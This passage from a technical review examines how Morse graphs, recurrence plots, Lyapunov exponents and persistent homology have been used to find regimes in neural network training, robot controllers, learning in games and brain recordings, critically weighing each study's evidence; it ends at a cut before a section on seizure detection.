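Eslami and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have published Morse graphs of network training. Their toolkit, DOODL3, discards almost all the weights. For each setting, they trained 100 copies of a network from random starting weights and kept only the two weights that varied most across the runs. They then fitted a Gaussian process as a surrogate map from the initial values of these two weights to their final values. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that draws a smooth surface through sample points and estimates the uncertainty between them. To find a cell's image, they applied the surrogate to the cell's four corners and drew arrows from it to every cell that touched the smallest rectangle around the results.

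After more epochs, a second node appeared in the iris classifier's graph. One node leads to the other, so they are not two separate attractors, and Eslami and colleagues note that they can be grouped into a single attractor for the whole region. They suggest that runs starting near the extra node may need longer to settle.

The extra node may not be real. Repeating the calculation with the same settings gave slightly different graphs, and finer grids added more nodes. Eslami and colleagues say they need further tests to rule out overfitting. They do not report Conley indices, which might have shown that the node must contain a recurrent set. Extra nodes on a finer grid can also be genuine, as in the population model of Kalies and colleagues, who point out that there may be no finest description, so the number of nodes may keep changing as the grid is refined.

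The second experiment used MNIST and a network with one convolutional layer. More epochs again gave more recurrent sets. This time, Eslami and colleagues also compared the nodes with the networks' behaviour. When networks' starting weights led to one of the nodes, their predictions and accuracies were more alike. This is the closest anyone has come to linking a Morse node to what a network does. However, Eslami and colleagues call the difference subtle and don't report testing whether chance could explain it.

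Neither experiment shows that training has separate regimes. The main weakness is the choice of two weights, whose final values also depend on all the other weights. Two runs can start with the same pair of values and end far apart, so there may be no true map from starting pair to final pair for the surrogate to approximate. The Gaussian process treats that scatter as noise, and the arrows leave it out because they follow the fitted surface at the corners. Keeping more weights would help, but the computing time grew exponentially with their number.

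### What theory guarantees for a surrogate

Where a true map exists, Gameiro and colleagues' theorem about small errors also covers surrogates that are piecewise-linear neural networks. The theorem requires the true map to be continuous and to send a bounded region into its own interior. If the surrogate is accurate enough, the nodes of its Morse graph can be grouped to match the chosen recurrent sets, in the right order and with the right Conley indices. Grouping is necessary because the surrogate may split one recurrent set into several nodes or add false ones. A network with any desired accuracy exists, but training may not find it.

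Network training may not satisfy these assumptions. The training map of a ReLU network is generally not continuous, because the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. Weight decay tends to keep the weights in a bounded region but does not guarantee it. Gameiro and colleagues also see no way to derive a sharp limit on the allowed error from finite data at this level of generality, because basin boundaries can be extremely intricate. The theorem therefore shows that the approach can work in principle, but it does not guarantee that any particular graph is correct.

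*Identifying Nonlinear Dynamics with High Confidence from Sparse Data* (2022) gives a confidence level for Morse graphs computed from Gaussian processes. If the arrows allow for enough uncertainty that the whole map lies within the bounds with probability at least 1 − δ, the graph and its indices are correct with at least that probability. This probability refers to maps drawn from the fitted process, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the true map resembles them. The method would not help where no two-weight map exists.

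### Compressing the state of a robot

Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, compress the whole state instead of discarding most of it. They wanted to know from which starting positions a robot's controller would succeed. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the controller from many starting states. Record pairs consisting of a state and the state a fixed time later.
2. Train three networks together. An encoder compresses each state into a few numbers, called the latent state. A decoder reconstructs the original from them, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state. Training penalises poor reconstructions and any gap between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the true next state.
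3. Divide the latent space into cells, discarding those far from any encoded data. Apply the dynamics network to each corner of a cell and draw a ball around the result. The radius is half the cell's diagonal multiplied by L, a limit on how much the learned dynamics can stretch distances. Every point in the cell is within half a diagonal of some corner, so the balls cover the cell's whole image. Draw an arrow to each cell that a ball touches.
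4. Compute the Morse graph and merge its nodes into three groups, for success, failure and undecided. To predict the outcome from a new starting state, encode it and look up its cell.

Learning a low-dimensional version of a system can greatly reduce the number of cells needed. One of their toy systems needs five cells along one axis and three along each of the others, or about 890,000 cells in 12 dimensions. (They give about 2 million because they counted one axis twice.) A learned two-dimensional version needed about 2,000.

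The table gives their results with two latent dimensions. Precision is the share of predicted successes that did succeed, and recall is the share of actual successes that the method predicted.

| System | Dimensions | Training runs | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 1,024 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 5 | 1,440 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
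| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 1,000 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 3,072 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |
| Humanoid with limited speed | 67 | 1,000 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% |
| Three-fingered hand lifting a cube | 54 | 1,915 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% |

Most starting states succeed for the 67-dimensional humanoid and the 96-dimensional hand, so a method can score well on them without separating success from failure. With three latent dimensions, the method put the humanoid's entire latent space in the success region and still had a precision of 89%, which implies that about 89% of the test runs succeeded. At that success rate, the two-dimensional version kept only about a quarter of the failures out of its success region. For the hand lifting a cube, always predicting success would score about as well as the method did. The pendulum is better evidence, because most of its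 starting states fail.

Vieira and colleagues restarted every trial that found fewer than two attractors. This is reasonable for a robot known to either succeed or fail, but it means finding two attractors is not evidence that two exist. They also say the data must include enough starting states near the boundary between success and failure, or the method will find only one attractor. With a tenth of the data, recall for the pendulum fell from 85% to 58%.

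Doubling the limit L for the humanoid raised precision by one percentage point but cut recall from 91% to 56%, because many more cells became undecided.

### Working from images

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robot's recorded state with video. It first reduces each frame to a black-and-white outline. The encoder then takes a short sequence of frames, because a single frame shows where a pole is but not which way it is swinging. Training also uses the success labels to pull the latent states of successful runs together and push those of failed runs away.

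With three latent dimensions, the method identified 73% of the humanoid's successful starts, up from 38% with two, and never labelled a failure as a success. For the cart, adding the third dimension raised the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.29 to 0.81. But when Aladin and colleagues trained on noisy images of the humanoid, the F-score with three dimensions was 0.30, compared with 0.84 on clean images.

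They applied the learned dynamics for 12 steps per map because this was the smallest number that gave a readable graph with few attractors. The number of attractors therefore depends partly on the settings. Someone who doesn't know how many training regimes to expect would need a different way to choose the number of steps.

### When a compressed map can be trusted

*Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* gives a condition under which an attractor in the latent space implies one in the full system. The learned dynamics must map a region N of the latent space into itself, at least some distance d from its boundary. For every full state that encodes into N, the result of encoding it and then applying the learned dynamics must differ by less than d from the result of applying the true dynamics and then encoding. The true next state then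 also encodes into N, so the system cannot leave the set of full states that encode into N, and that set must contain an attractor.

In practice, nobody can check every state, but a sample can reveal violations. The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. In a 13-dimensional model of a coral population, the sampled data violated it, yet a one-dimensional latent map still recovered the two known attractors and an unstable node between them. However, the encoder mapped the known unstable state into the region of one of the attractors. The researchers suggest that this happened because they had much less data near the unstable state.

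Errors in the learned map can also create attractors. For a three-dimensional population model, a latent map produced a third attractor that a direct calculation had not found. The grid cells were much smaller than the map's estimated error, so the map was not accurate enough for a grid that fine. Doubling the cells' width in one direction left two attractors, though one of the four-step cycles then looked like a two-step cycle.

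The method did better on an equation with two stable patterns, which the researchers simulated using 64 numbers. With three latent dimensions, it assigned only 0.07% of starting states to the wrong pattern, but it left 40% undecided.

Even a latent map that makes no errors can merge attractors. In the one-weight example, training sends w to 1.3w − 0.3w³. If the encoder records only z = w², the next value of z is exactly z(1.3 − 0.3z)², so the latent map can predict it without error. But the latent map has one attractor, at z = 1, while the full map has two, at w = −1 and w = 1. This doesn't matter if the network gives the same outputs at both values of w, but otherwise the encoder hides a difference in behaviour.

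### From robots to training runs

Unlike a robot under a fixed controller, a training run often does not follow the same rule throughout, because the learning rate changes on a schedule and so each step has its own map. Adding the step number to the state would restore a single map, but no state could then recur, since the step number only goes up. A schedule that ends at zero also freezes the weights wherever they are. The cleanest experiment would use a constant learning rate, include the optimiser's running averages in the state, and widen each cell's image to allow for the random batches.

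The encoder would also have to give every equivalent ordering of a layer's neurons the same code. Otherwise, one solution could appear as millions of separate attractors. Most importantly, each latent state has to contain enough information to determine the next one. This is easier in the robot studies because controllers often restrict a machine to a few coordinated patterns of movement. Nobody has shown that a latent state of two or three numbers is enough to describe the training of a language model.

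### Learning in games

Researchers have applied Conley's ideas more directly to players who learn in games, where the space can be small enough to analyse without compression. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses them to rank competing agents. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. In the response graph, each profile is a node, and an arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can make that change by switching strategy and would gain from it. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) describes a Markov-Conley chain as the long-run distribution of a random walk within a strongly connected component that no arrow leaves. Such a component corresponds to an attracting node of a Morse graph, with profiles in place of cells.

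In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Whoever is losing wants to switch, so the arrows run through all four profiles in a cycle, and the random walk spends a quarter of its time at each. If instead both players win when the coins match, the walk ends at either two heads or two tails.

α-Rank also allows occasional switches that make a player worse off. The walk can then reach every profile and has a single long-run distribution, which gives the ranking. The computing time is polynomial in the number of profiles, but the number of profiles has the same problem as the number of cells. Ten players with ten strategies each have ten billion profiles.

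The usual prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) uses the Conley index to prove that, for some games, no learning rule can have exactly the Nash equilibria as its recurrent states. In the game used for the proof, the equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional space of strategies. If they were the only recurrent states, every starting point would lead to the loop, and the loop's Conley index would have to match that of the whole space. The loop has a hole and the space does not, so a learning rule that makes every equilibrium recurrent must also have other recurrent states.

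According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), proofs that learning reaches a Nash equilibrium mostly cover special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) instead describes where learning ends up using the recurrent parts of the dynamics, as defined by Conley.

In these games, a node already describes behaviour, because it represents the strategies the players use. A training study could similarly use behavioural regimes as nodes and count how often runs move between them. But a network's current behaviour may not determine how its behaviour changes next. Nanda and colleagues' network behaved for thousands of epochs as if it had only memorised its training data, while its internal structure changed. So of two networks in the same regime, one could be much closer to leaving it.

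### What a language-model study would need

Fine-tuning with a small adapter is the most realistic case, since a rank-one adapter is only two vectors. A study would need many runs from varied starting points. Fine-tuning runs usually begin from the same model, with an adapter that initially has no effect, so changing the random seed explores very little of the space. Researchers could instead start from adapters partway between a well-behaved one and a misaligned one, which would put more data near any boundary between basins. A study on the scale of the robot studies would need at least 1,000 runs. At 300 steps each, the length of the shortest runs of Malhotra and colleagues, that is at least 300,000 training steps for one dataset, and a different dataset would need its own graph. In 1,000 runs, a behaviour that arose from 1% of the starting points would appear only about ten times.

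The latent map would then have to make accurate predictions from starting points the encoder had never seen. To test this, researchers could train the model for a few steps from each point, encode the result, and compare it with the map's prediction. The cells should be no smaller than the typical prediction error, and the attractors should persist when researchers retrain the encoder or add a latent dimension. The results would also have to include encoders that yield only one attractor.

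Finally, each attractor needs a behavioural label, based on giving every training run the same tests when it ends. An attractor should count as a regime only if the runs that end there behave alike. When successful and failed runs shared an attractor, Aladin and colleagues gave it the majority's label, which would hide the cases that matter here, where runs end in the same attractor but behave differently. A latent map that recorded only the distance moved along the main direction of change would also put Nghiem and colleagues' two Llama runs in the same cell, even though they gave misaligned answers at very different rates.

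## Recurrence analysis of training runs

Recurrence analysis needs only one training run, unlike a Morse graph. It compares every checkpoint with every other and marks the pairs where the model was in nearly the same state.

### The recurrence matrix and its measures

Let x(1), …, x(N) be the states recorded at N checkpoints, and let d be the distance between two states. The recurrence matrix is a square grid with

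R(i, j) = 1 if d(x(i), x(j)) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A recurrence plot is a picture of this grid with a mark for every 1. The main diagonal is always full because every state is at distance 0 from itself.

Recurrence quantification replaces the picture with numbers. Bianchi, Livi and Alippi (2016), in *Investigating echo state networks dynamics by means of recurrence analysis*, define three of the four standard measures, and *Extended Recurrence Plot Analysis and its Application to ERP Data* defines the fourth, trapping time:

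- The recurrence rate is the share of cells that contain a mark.
- Determinism is the share of marks that lie on diagonal lines of some minimum length, often two. A diagonal line means that the run retraced part of its path. For example, the states at checkpoints 50, 51 and 52 might be close to those at 10, 11 and 12, in that order.
- Laminarity is the share of marks that lie on vertical lines. A vertical line means that the model stayed close to one particular state for several checkpoints in a row.
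- Trapping time is the average length of the vertical lines.

A solid block on the main diagonal means that all the states in one stretch of the run are close to each other. A block away from the diagonal means that the model later returned to the same region. *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2018) notes that researchers often leave the main diagonal out of the recurrence rate, because each state is trivially close to itself.

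### A jump, a cycle and a drift

Suppose six checkpoints have the states 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9, and the threshold is 0.5. The first three states are within 0.2 of each other, as are the last three, but the two groups are at least 2.7 apart. The plot therefore has two 3-by-3 blocks, and the corner where they meet marks a change of regime after the third state. Here it is beside the plots of a cycle (0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3) and a steady drift (0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0):

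```
Jump           Cycle          Drift
■ ■ ■ · · ·    ■ · ■ · ■ ·    ■ · · · · ·
■ ■ ■ · · ·    · ■ · ■ · ■    · ■ · · · ·
■ ■ ■ · · ·    ■ · ■ · ■ ·    · · ■ · · ·
· · · ■ ■ ■    · ■ · ■ · ■    · · · ■ · ·
· · · ■ ■ ■    ■ · ■ · ■ ·    · · · · ■ ·
· · · ■ ■ ■    · ■ · ■ · ■    · · · · · ■
```

The drift covers about the same distance as the jump but marks only the main diagonal, because even neighbouring states are 0.6 apart. The table gives the measures for lines of at least two marks. The recurrence rate and determinism exclude the main diagonal, while the other two measures include it. The last row shows the same drift with checkpoints saved twice as often, so neighbouring states are 0.3 apart.

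| States | Recurrence rate | Determinism | Laminarity | Trapping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 40% | 67% | 100% | 3 |
| Cycle | 40% | 100% | 0% | none |
| Drift | 0% | none | 0% | none |
| Drift, saved twice as often | 18% | 100% | 100% | 2.8 |

Laminarity distinguishes the jump from the cycle, which the recurrence rate cannot do. In the last row, however, saving more checkpoints gives the drift a laminarity of 100% and nearly the same trapping time as the jump, although the model never settles or returns. The drift's marks form a narrow band along the main diagonal because each state is close to the ones just before and after it. The usual remedy is to ignore pairs of checkpoints that are close in time, which removes the band but leaves most of a long block.

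Saving checkpoints too rarely can also mislead. If a run alternates between two states at every step, a researcher who saves every 100 steps always records the same state, so the recurrence plot is a single solid block.

### Why drifting weights suit the method badly

Weights often drift. With a small learning rate, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step until the gradient vanishes, so a run can pass near its earlier weights but never return to them exactly. Danovski and colleagues also measured how far each weight of their iris classifier travelled in total and how far it ended from its starting value. They found no weights that travelled far but ended near where they started, though many would have done so if the weights were wandering at random.

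The weights keep moving after the network has learned the task. Danovski and colleagues think the most plausible reason is the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classifiers. Once every answer is right, the network can still lower this loss by assigning higher probabilities to those answers, so the weights keep growing slowly. Their experiments did not use weight decay, which might have stopped the growth.

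A recurrence plot can look different depending on whether it compares checkpoints by their weights or by their outputs. For example, a model with one weight w might give the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). As w goes from 5 to 6 to 7, this probability goes from 0.993 to 0.998 to 0.999. A plot that compares the weights with a threshold of 0.5 shows only the main diagonal for these three checkpoints. Comparing the probabilities with a threshold of 0.01 produces a solid block instead, which better describes a model whose behaviour has almost stopped changing.

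Outputs on fixed prompts are therefore usually a better choice for finding behavioural regimes. Activations may also work, but they can grow with the weights, so cosine distance is safer than Euclidean distance. However, outputs can stay the same while the network changes internally. In the grokking network of Nanda and colleagues, a recurrence plot of accuracy would probably show one block for the 8,000 epochs in which the circular method was forming.

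### Choosing the threshold

Bianchi and colleagues set the threshold as a percentage of the average distance between states. They say this choice usually affects the numbers but not the general properties of the system that the plot reveals. This holds for the jump above, where any threshold from 0.2 to just under 2.7 gives the same two blocks, but not for the drift, where raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 adds the band.

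When a run converges smoothly, the start of the solid block in its recurrence plot depends on the threshold. Suppose a model covers half the remaining distance to its final state between each checkpoint and the next. The block begins at checkpoint 4 (counting the start as 0) with a threshold of 10% of the total distance, and at checkpoint 7 with a threshold of 1%. A researcher should therefore believe in a boundary only if it stays in place over a wide range of thresholds.

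Another option is to fix the recurrence rate and let it determine the threshold, which makes plots with different scales comparable. The recurrence rate is then no longer a finding, and every plot contains marks even if the run never returns to an earlier state. For example, in a steady drift of 1,000 checkpoints, a fixed rate of 3% gives a band reaching about 15 checkpoints to either side of the diagonal.

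*Detecting event-related recurrences by symbolic analysis* (2014) gives a rule for finding regimes automatically. Each checkpoint starts with its own number as a label, then takes the label of an earlier checkpoint if one is close to it. The labels for the jump become 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4. A seventh state close to 0 would get the label 1, marking it as a return to the first regime. However, at a threshold of 0.6, repeating the rule until the labels stop changing gives all six states of the drift the label 1, even though its ends are 3 apart.

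Recurrence plots are closely related to persistent homology. If the checkpoints are treated as a point cloud, the marks off the plot's main diagonal are the edges of the Vietoris-Rips complex at scale ε, and the final labels are its connected components. An H0 diagram summarises these components across all thresholds. The jump has four deaths at 0.1 and one at 2.7, so two groups stay separate over a wide range of scales. The drift has five deaths at 0.6, so it doesn't split into a few clear groups at any scale. The diagram ignores the order of the checkpoints, so the recurrence plot is still needed to date the change.

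### The cost of comparing every pair

N checkpoints have N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of checkpoints roughly quadruples the work. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes a realistic schedule for a small network, with 100,000 training steps saved every 100 steps, which gives about 1,000 checkpoints and 500,000 pairs. Saving every step would give about 5 billion pairs, and the distances alone would take 20 GB at 4 bytes each.

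The amount of computation also depends on the size of each state. Comparing two copies of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2,300 times as much arithmetic as comparing their activations on 750 prompts in one layer of width 4,096. Analysing 1,000 checkpoints is manageable with activations or outputs, but storing the full weights alone would take 14 TB.

### Lyapunov exponents and chaos in training

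No one appears to have published a recurrence quantification of training checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from studies that measure how quickly two almost identical runs separate. If the gap between them grows roughly as e^(λt) over t steps, λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means tiny differences grow exponentially, which is characteristic of chaos.

For the iris classifier at a learning rate of 1, Danovski and colleagues estimated an average exponent of about 0.33 from 500 starting points, each with five slightly altered copies. At that rate, the gap between a run and its altered copy grows by about 39% per step, or a hundred-million-fold in 56 steps. The average is probably somewhat high because they discarded about a tenth of the starting points, where the growth was below 0.05 or did not fit an exponential curve well. The exponent also describes only an early stretch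 of training.

At a learning rate of 5, the loss alternated between stretches in which it jumped among three narrow bands and stretches in which it was irregular. In a recurrence plot, the first kind would appear as long diagonal lines three steps apart, and the second as shorter, broken lines. A few weights caused the switching, while the rest hardly moved. The network was learning little, so the run is not an ideal case for recurrence analysis.

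Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, studied a larger network, with about 50,000 weights, on MNIST. They again found three learning-rate regimes. The loss fell smoothly at small rates and irregularly at intermediate rates, and learning failed at large rates. They estimated exponents from 50 starting points with five altered copies each. Around a rate of 7.5, nearly every starting point had a positive exponent, and the network also needed the fewest epochs to reach 90% accuracy. A positive exponent is therefore not in itself a warning sign, because some instability can accompany fast learning.

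Both studies used the whole dataset at every step. With random batches, two copies stay comparable only if they receive the same batches in the same order. Learning-rate regimes describe differences between runs, so a positive exponent doesn't show when a model's behaviour changed during a run.

### Reducing each checkpoint to one number

Jiménez-González and colleagues also compressed each run into a scalar embedding, with one number per epoch. They started from the matrix of pairwise distances that is thresholded to make a recurrence plot, and found numbers z(1), …, z(N) whose differences match those distances as closely as possible.

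The calculation, described in *Scalar embedding of temporal network trajectories* (Lacasa, Marín-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back the overall average and multiplies by −1/2. The embedding is the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix times the square root of its eigenvalue. For the jump above, the calculation returns the original six states minus their average of 1.55, possibly with all signs reversed.

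Lacasa and colleagues tested whether the embedding can reveal a change at a known time. They built a sequence of 500 artificial networks in which the first 250 repeated a pattern every 50 steps and the rest repeated one every 60. Every network had the same number of nodes and links, so counting them could not reveal the switch. The embedding changed at step 250. This is encouraging, but the test used an abrupt switch between two repeating patterns, and training seldom repeats a pattern.

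On MNIST, the embedding reduced 50,000 numbers to one and still gave nearly the same relationship between learning rate and Lyapunov exponent as the full set of weights. If a gap grows exponentially, its projection onto almost any direction grows at the same rate, so this agreement is less surprising than Jiménez-González and colleagues find it. It does not show that the embedding keeps much other information about the run.

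They also used embeddings of the runs to estimate when two nearby runs lose all resemblance. At a learning rate of 10, the gap between the two runs' embeddings grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. Across starting points, the time when the gap levelled off correlated at 0.69 with the time when the two accuracy curves stopped moving together. They consider the embedding more reliable than accuracy, because very different weights can give the same accuracy, as happens before grokking. For someone interested in behaviour, though, this is a reason to treat the two measurements separately.

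The full distance matrix is safer than the embedding for finding returns to earlier states. Two states that differ only in a direction the embedding leaves out get the same embedded value, so the model can seem to have returned when it has not. Adding a checkpoint can also change the embedded values of all earlier checkpoints, whereas a recurrence plot with a fixed threshold only gains a row and a column.

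### Recurrence plots of running networks

In earlier work, Bianchi and colleagues applied recurrence plots to echo state networks, in which the internal connections keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the output layer. They recorded the activity of the internal neurons while the network processed a signal, so their plots compare moments in the network's operation rather than stages of training.

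When the internal connections were weak enough to keep the network stable, a sine wave produced regular diagonal lines in the recurrence plots of both the input and the neurons. With stronger connections, the neurons' lines became short and erratic. The longest diagonal line tended to be shorter when the Lyapunov exponent was higher, with correlations of −0.74 for the sine wave and −0.65 for a mildly chaotic signal.

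Such networks often predict best near the edge of instability. Bianchi and colleagues located this edge by finding where the recurrence measures began to vary widely among 15 randomly built networks. For the sine wave, the estimate from the recurrence rate was less than half as far from the best-performing settings as the estimate from the Lyapunov exponent. For the chaotic signal, it was about a quarter as far. This is good evidence that recurrence measures can detect a change in a network's dynamics, but the method compares many networks at each setting, so it cannot monitor a single training run. Bianchi and colleagues suggested extending the analysis to fully trained recurrent networks.

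Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made recurrence plots of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as it wrote answers. The plots compared the model's internal states at different generated tokens, with the recurrence rate fixed at 3% or 5%. Plots of the first layer looked mostly random, while those of the last layer had short diagonals and blocks. The boundaries between blocks often coincided with changes of topic, and regular stripes appeared when the model wrote lists. The link between blocks and behaviour is plausible, but Jaca and colleagues read the plots by eye and do not report how often the topic changed without a new block. The model's weights also stayed fixed, so the plots do not show changes during training.

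The closest test on training runs uses a method related to recurrence analysis. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, cut a training log into short overlapping pieces and estimated a dimension from the distances between similar pieces, ignoring pairs close in time. They point out that such methods rely on a run returning to regions it has already visited, but a run may pass through a region only once.

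They tried to detect when they had frozen layers of an image classifier, pruned its weights or lowered its learning rate. When the timing varied from run to run, their measure missed some changes and raised false alarms. A simpler rule, based on the average change in the length of the weight vector from one step to the next, caught every change without a false alarm. In a second test, they tried to predict sudden spikes in the loss of small transformers learning modular addition. Their measure gave advance warning of 22 of the 23 spikes, while a simple measure of the loss curve's roughness gave warning of all 23 with the same rate of false alarms.

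## Evidence from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have applied persistent homology and recurrence analysis to brain activity, and can often check the results against an animal's movements or a doctor's diagnosis. Neurons fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. The firing rates of all recorded neurons at one moment form a vector, so a recording session gives a point cloud with one point per moment.

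### The ring in head-direction cells

Head-direction cells each fire most when the animal faces a particular way. If a group of them represents only direction, its activity should lie on a ring, because a full turn brings the group back to its starting state. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, looked for this ring in recordings from seven mice. They smoothed each neuron's spikes over about a second, treated the group's activity at each moment as a point, and projected the points onto their first six principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They then thinned the set of points, found its longest-lived loop and gave each moment an angle based on its position around the loop. The angle closely followed the mouse's head direction, which they had not used to find the loop.

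The ring was clearer in some recordings than in others, and in some diagrams the loop was hard to tell from noise. Rybakken and colleagues also warn that projecting a point cloud onto too few components can make it cross itself, for example by flattening a ring into a figure of eight, which has two loops instead of one.

*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* (Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues, 2019) found the ring in the same two brain areas in mice, both when they were awake and during REM sleep. A sleeping mouse is not turning its head, so the ring cannot simply reflect its current movements.

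The loop must also be matched to behaviour. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for brain recordings, notes that persistent homology alone gives only candidate holes, so the researcher still has to test whether position around a hole means anything. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) does this by comparing the loop with a list of candidate variables, and its method correctly identified head direction. The method also recovered the order of seven head-direction cells around the circle without any tracking data.

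### The torus in grid cells

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a grid of equilateral triangles. Grid cells form modules, whose members share a spacing but have patterns shifted relative to each other. When an animal walks one spacing along the pattern in either of two independent directions, the whole module returns to its earlier state. The module's activity should therefore lie on a torus, which has one component, two loops and a cavity.

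Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules. They set aside grid cells that also responded to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells per module while the rats foraged in an open arena. They prepared the data in five steps:

1. Smooth the spikes over about 50 milliseconds, sample the firing rates every 50 milliseconds, and drop moments when the rat was nearly still.
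2. Keep the 15,000 moments with the highest average firing rate.
3. Standardise the rates and project them onto six principal components.
4. Select 1,200 points that represent the densest parts of the cloud.
5. Replace the distances with a measure of how strongly points belong to each other's neighbourhoods, and compute the persistence diagram.

All six modules showed the four long-lived features of a torus. As a control, Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shifting each neuron's activity in time by its own random amount. This preserves each neuron's firing pattern but destroys the coordination between neurons. The four features in the real data lasted longer than any feature in the shifted data. Gardner and colleagues still call the test a heuristic because the statistics of persistence diagrams are not well established.

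They found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one of the other two modules, the torus appeared in slow-wave sleep when they kept only the 69 cells that tended to fire in bursts. They tried this after finding no torus in the whole module, so this result is weaker evidence than the other four.

Their best evidence is that, in at least five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the firing of individual cells better than the rat's actual position in the arena did. To keep the test fair, they took the torus coordinates from a session in a different environment and left out the cell whose firing they were predicting. This test adds to the shuffling result, which shows that the cells are coordinated, by showing that the torus describes their coordination.

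*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, using both electrodes and calcium imaging, which detects activity as fluorescence. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity* (2025) reconstructs an animal's path from the torus of a single module.

### How much depends on preparing the data

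di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, reanalysed the rat recordings with a graded score instead of a yes-or-no test. The score compares a diagram with an idealised copy that keeps the two longest loops, or the longest cavity, and shrinks every other feature. A score of 1 means a perfect match. One module that had passed the shuffle test scored 0.60 for loops but only 0.34 for its cavity, while a clearer module scored 0.77 and 0.81.

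The loop score depended on which cells were included and how many. When di Sarra and colleagues added the cells that also responded to head direction, one module's score fell from 0.75 to 0.23. In the module with the widest spacing, the score stayed low until the sample reached about 50 cells, then rose almost linearly up to the full 149.

Scores also dropped drastically when random moments were used instead of the most active ones. The torus's coordinates predicted firing in a separate session too, so this drop does not make it an artefact. But a researcher who had sampled moments at random might have concluded that there was no torus.

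They also shifted the time of every spike by a small random amount. The torus broke down when the typical shift reached between 103 and 484 milliseconds, depending on the module, although the hexagonal firing maps of single cells hardly changed. The topological summary can therefore change greatly while the usual description of what each cell represents hardly changes. Their simulations suggest that brain rhythms of about 4 and 8 cycles per second help produce the torus by coordinating the cells' firing.

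A predicted shape can guide how data are prepared. Gardner and colleagues compared different numbers of components and found the predicted torus clearest with six. They also had an independent reason to stop at six, because later components carried little information about the rat's position. Without a prediction or an independent reason, choosing the setting that gives the clearest loop can easily produce meaningless loops.

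### Topology as animals develop and learn

The closest parallel to following a network through training is a study of newborn rats. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found the ring by day 9 after birth and the torus by day 10. At that age, the pups' eyes and ears were still closed and they could not walk on four legs. They began exploring around day 15 or 16, and the internal maps then gradually aligned with landmarks. Individual cells had stable grid patterns by three weeks.

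The internal structure therefore came well before the behaviour it supports, as it did in the grokking network of Nanda and colleagues. The order is convincing because the gap is several days, but the exact dates are less certain. A torus can exist before there is enough coordinated activity, or a large enough sample of cells, to reveal it. The recordings included up to about 1,000 neurons at once from day 8, according to a seminar announcement from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. The torus also appeared just as the network's activity became less synchronised and its inhibitory connections increased, so Guardamagna and colleagues may have dated a general change in activity as well as the map's formation.

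This result concerns development rather than learning a task. The pups had little experience of moving through space, and Guardamagna and colleagues conclude that the maps are largely built in and later anchored to the world. A network trained from random weights starts without such built-in structure. Fine-tuning may be closer to the later stage, when experience adjusts an existing structure.

Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* that large recordings spanning the learning of a task are only now becoming possible. They add that it is generally unclear whether the usual summaries of neural activity are enough to explain changes in behaviour.

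*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* followed the same thousands of cells over days as mice learned to use visual cues. In one representative mouse, a three-dimensional picture of the activity looked fairly unstructured in the first session and like a hub with spokes by the second day. Persistent homology might not confirm this visual impression. If activity travels out and back along the same spoke, the shape has one component and no loops, like a solid ball.

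Manifold capacity, a geometric measure that reflects how easily a simple readout can separate groups of responses, has a more direct link to behaviour. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* reports that training zebrafish to tell odours apart separated the neural activity for the relevant odours from the rest, and that manifold capacity predicted how well individual fish performed. The fish could improve without a hole opening or closing in the shape of their neural activity.

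Zigzag persistence could follow such changes from one session to the next. So far, *Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli* (2026) has applied it over a shorter period, to activity in the visual cortex of mice watching videos.

### Detecting seizures with persistent entropy

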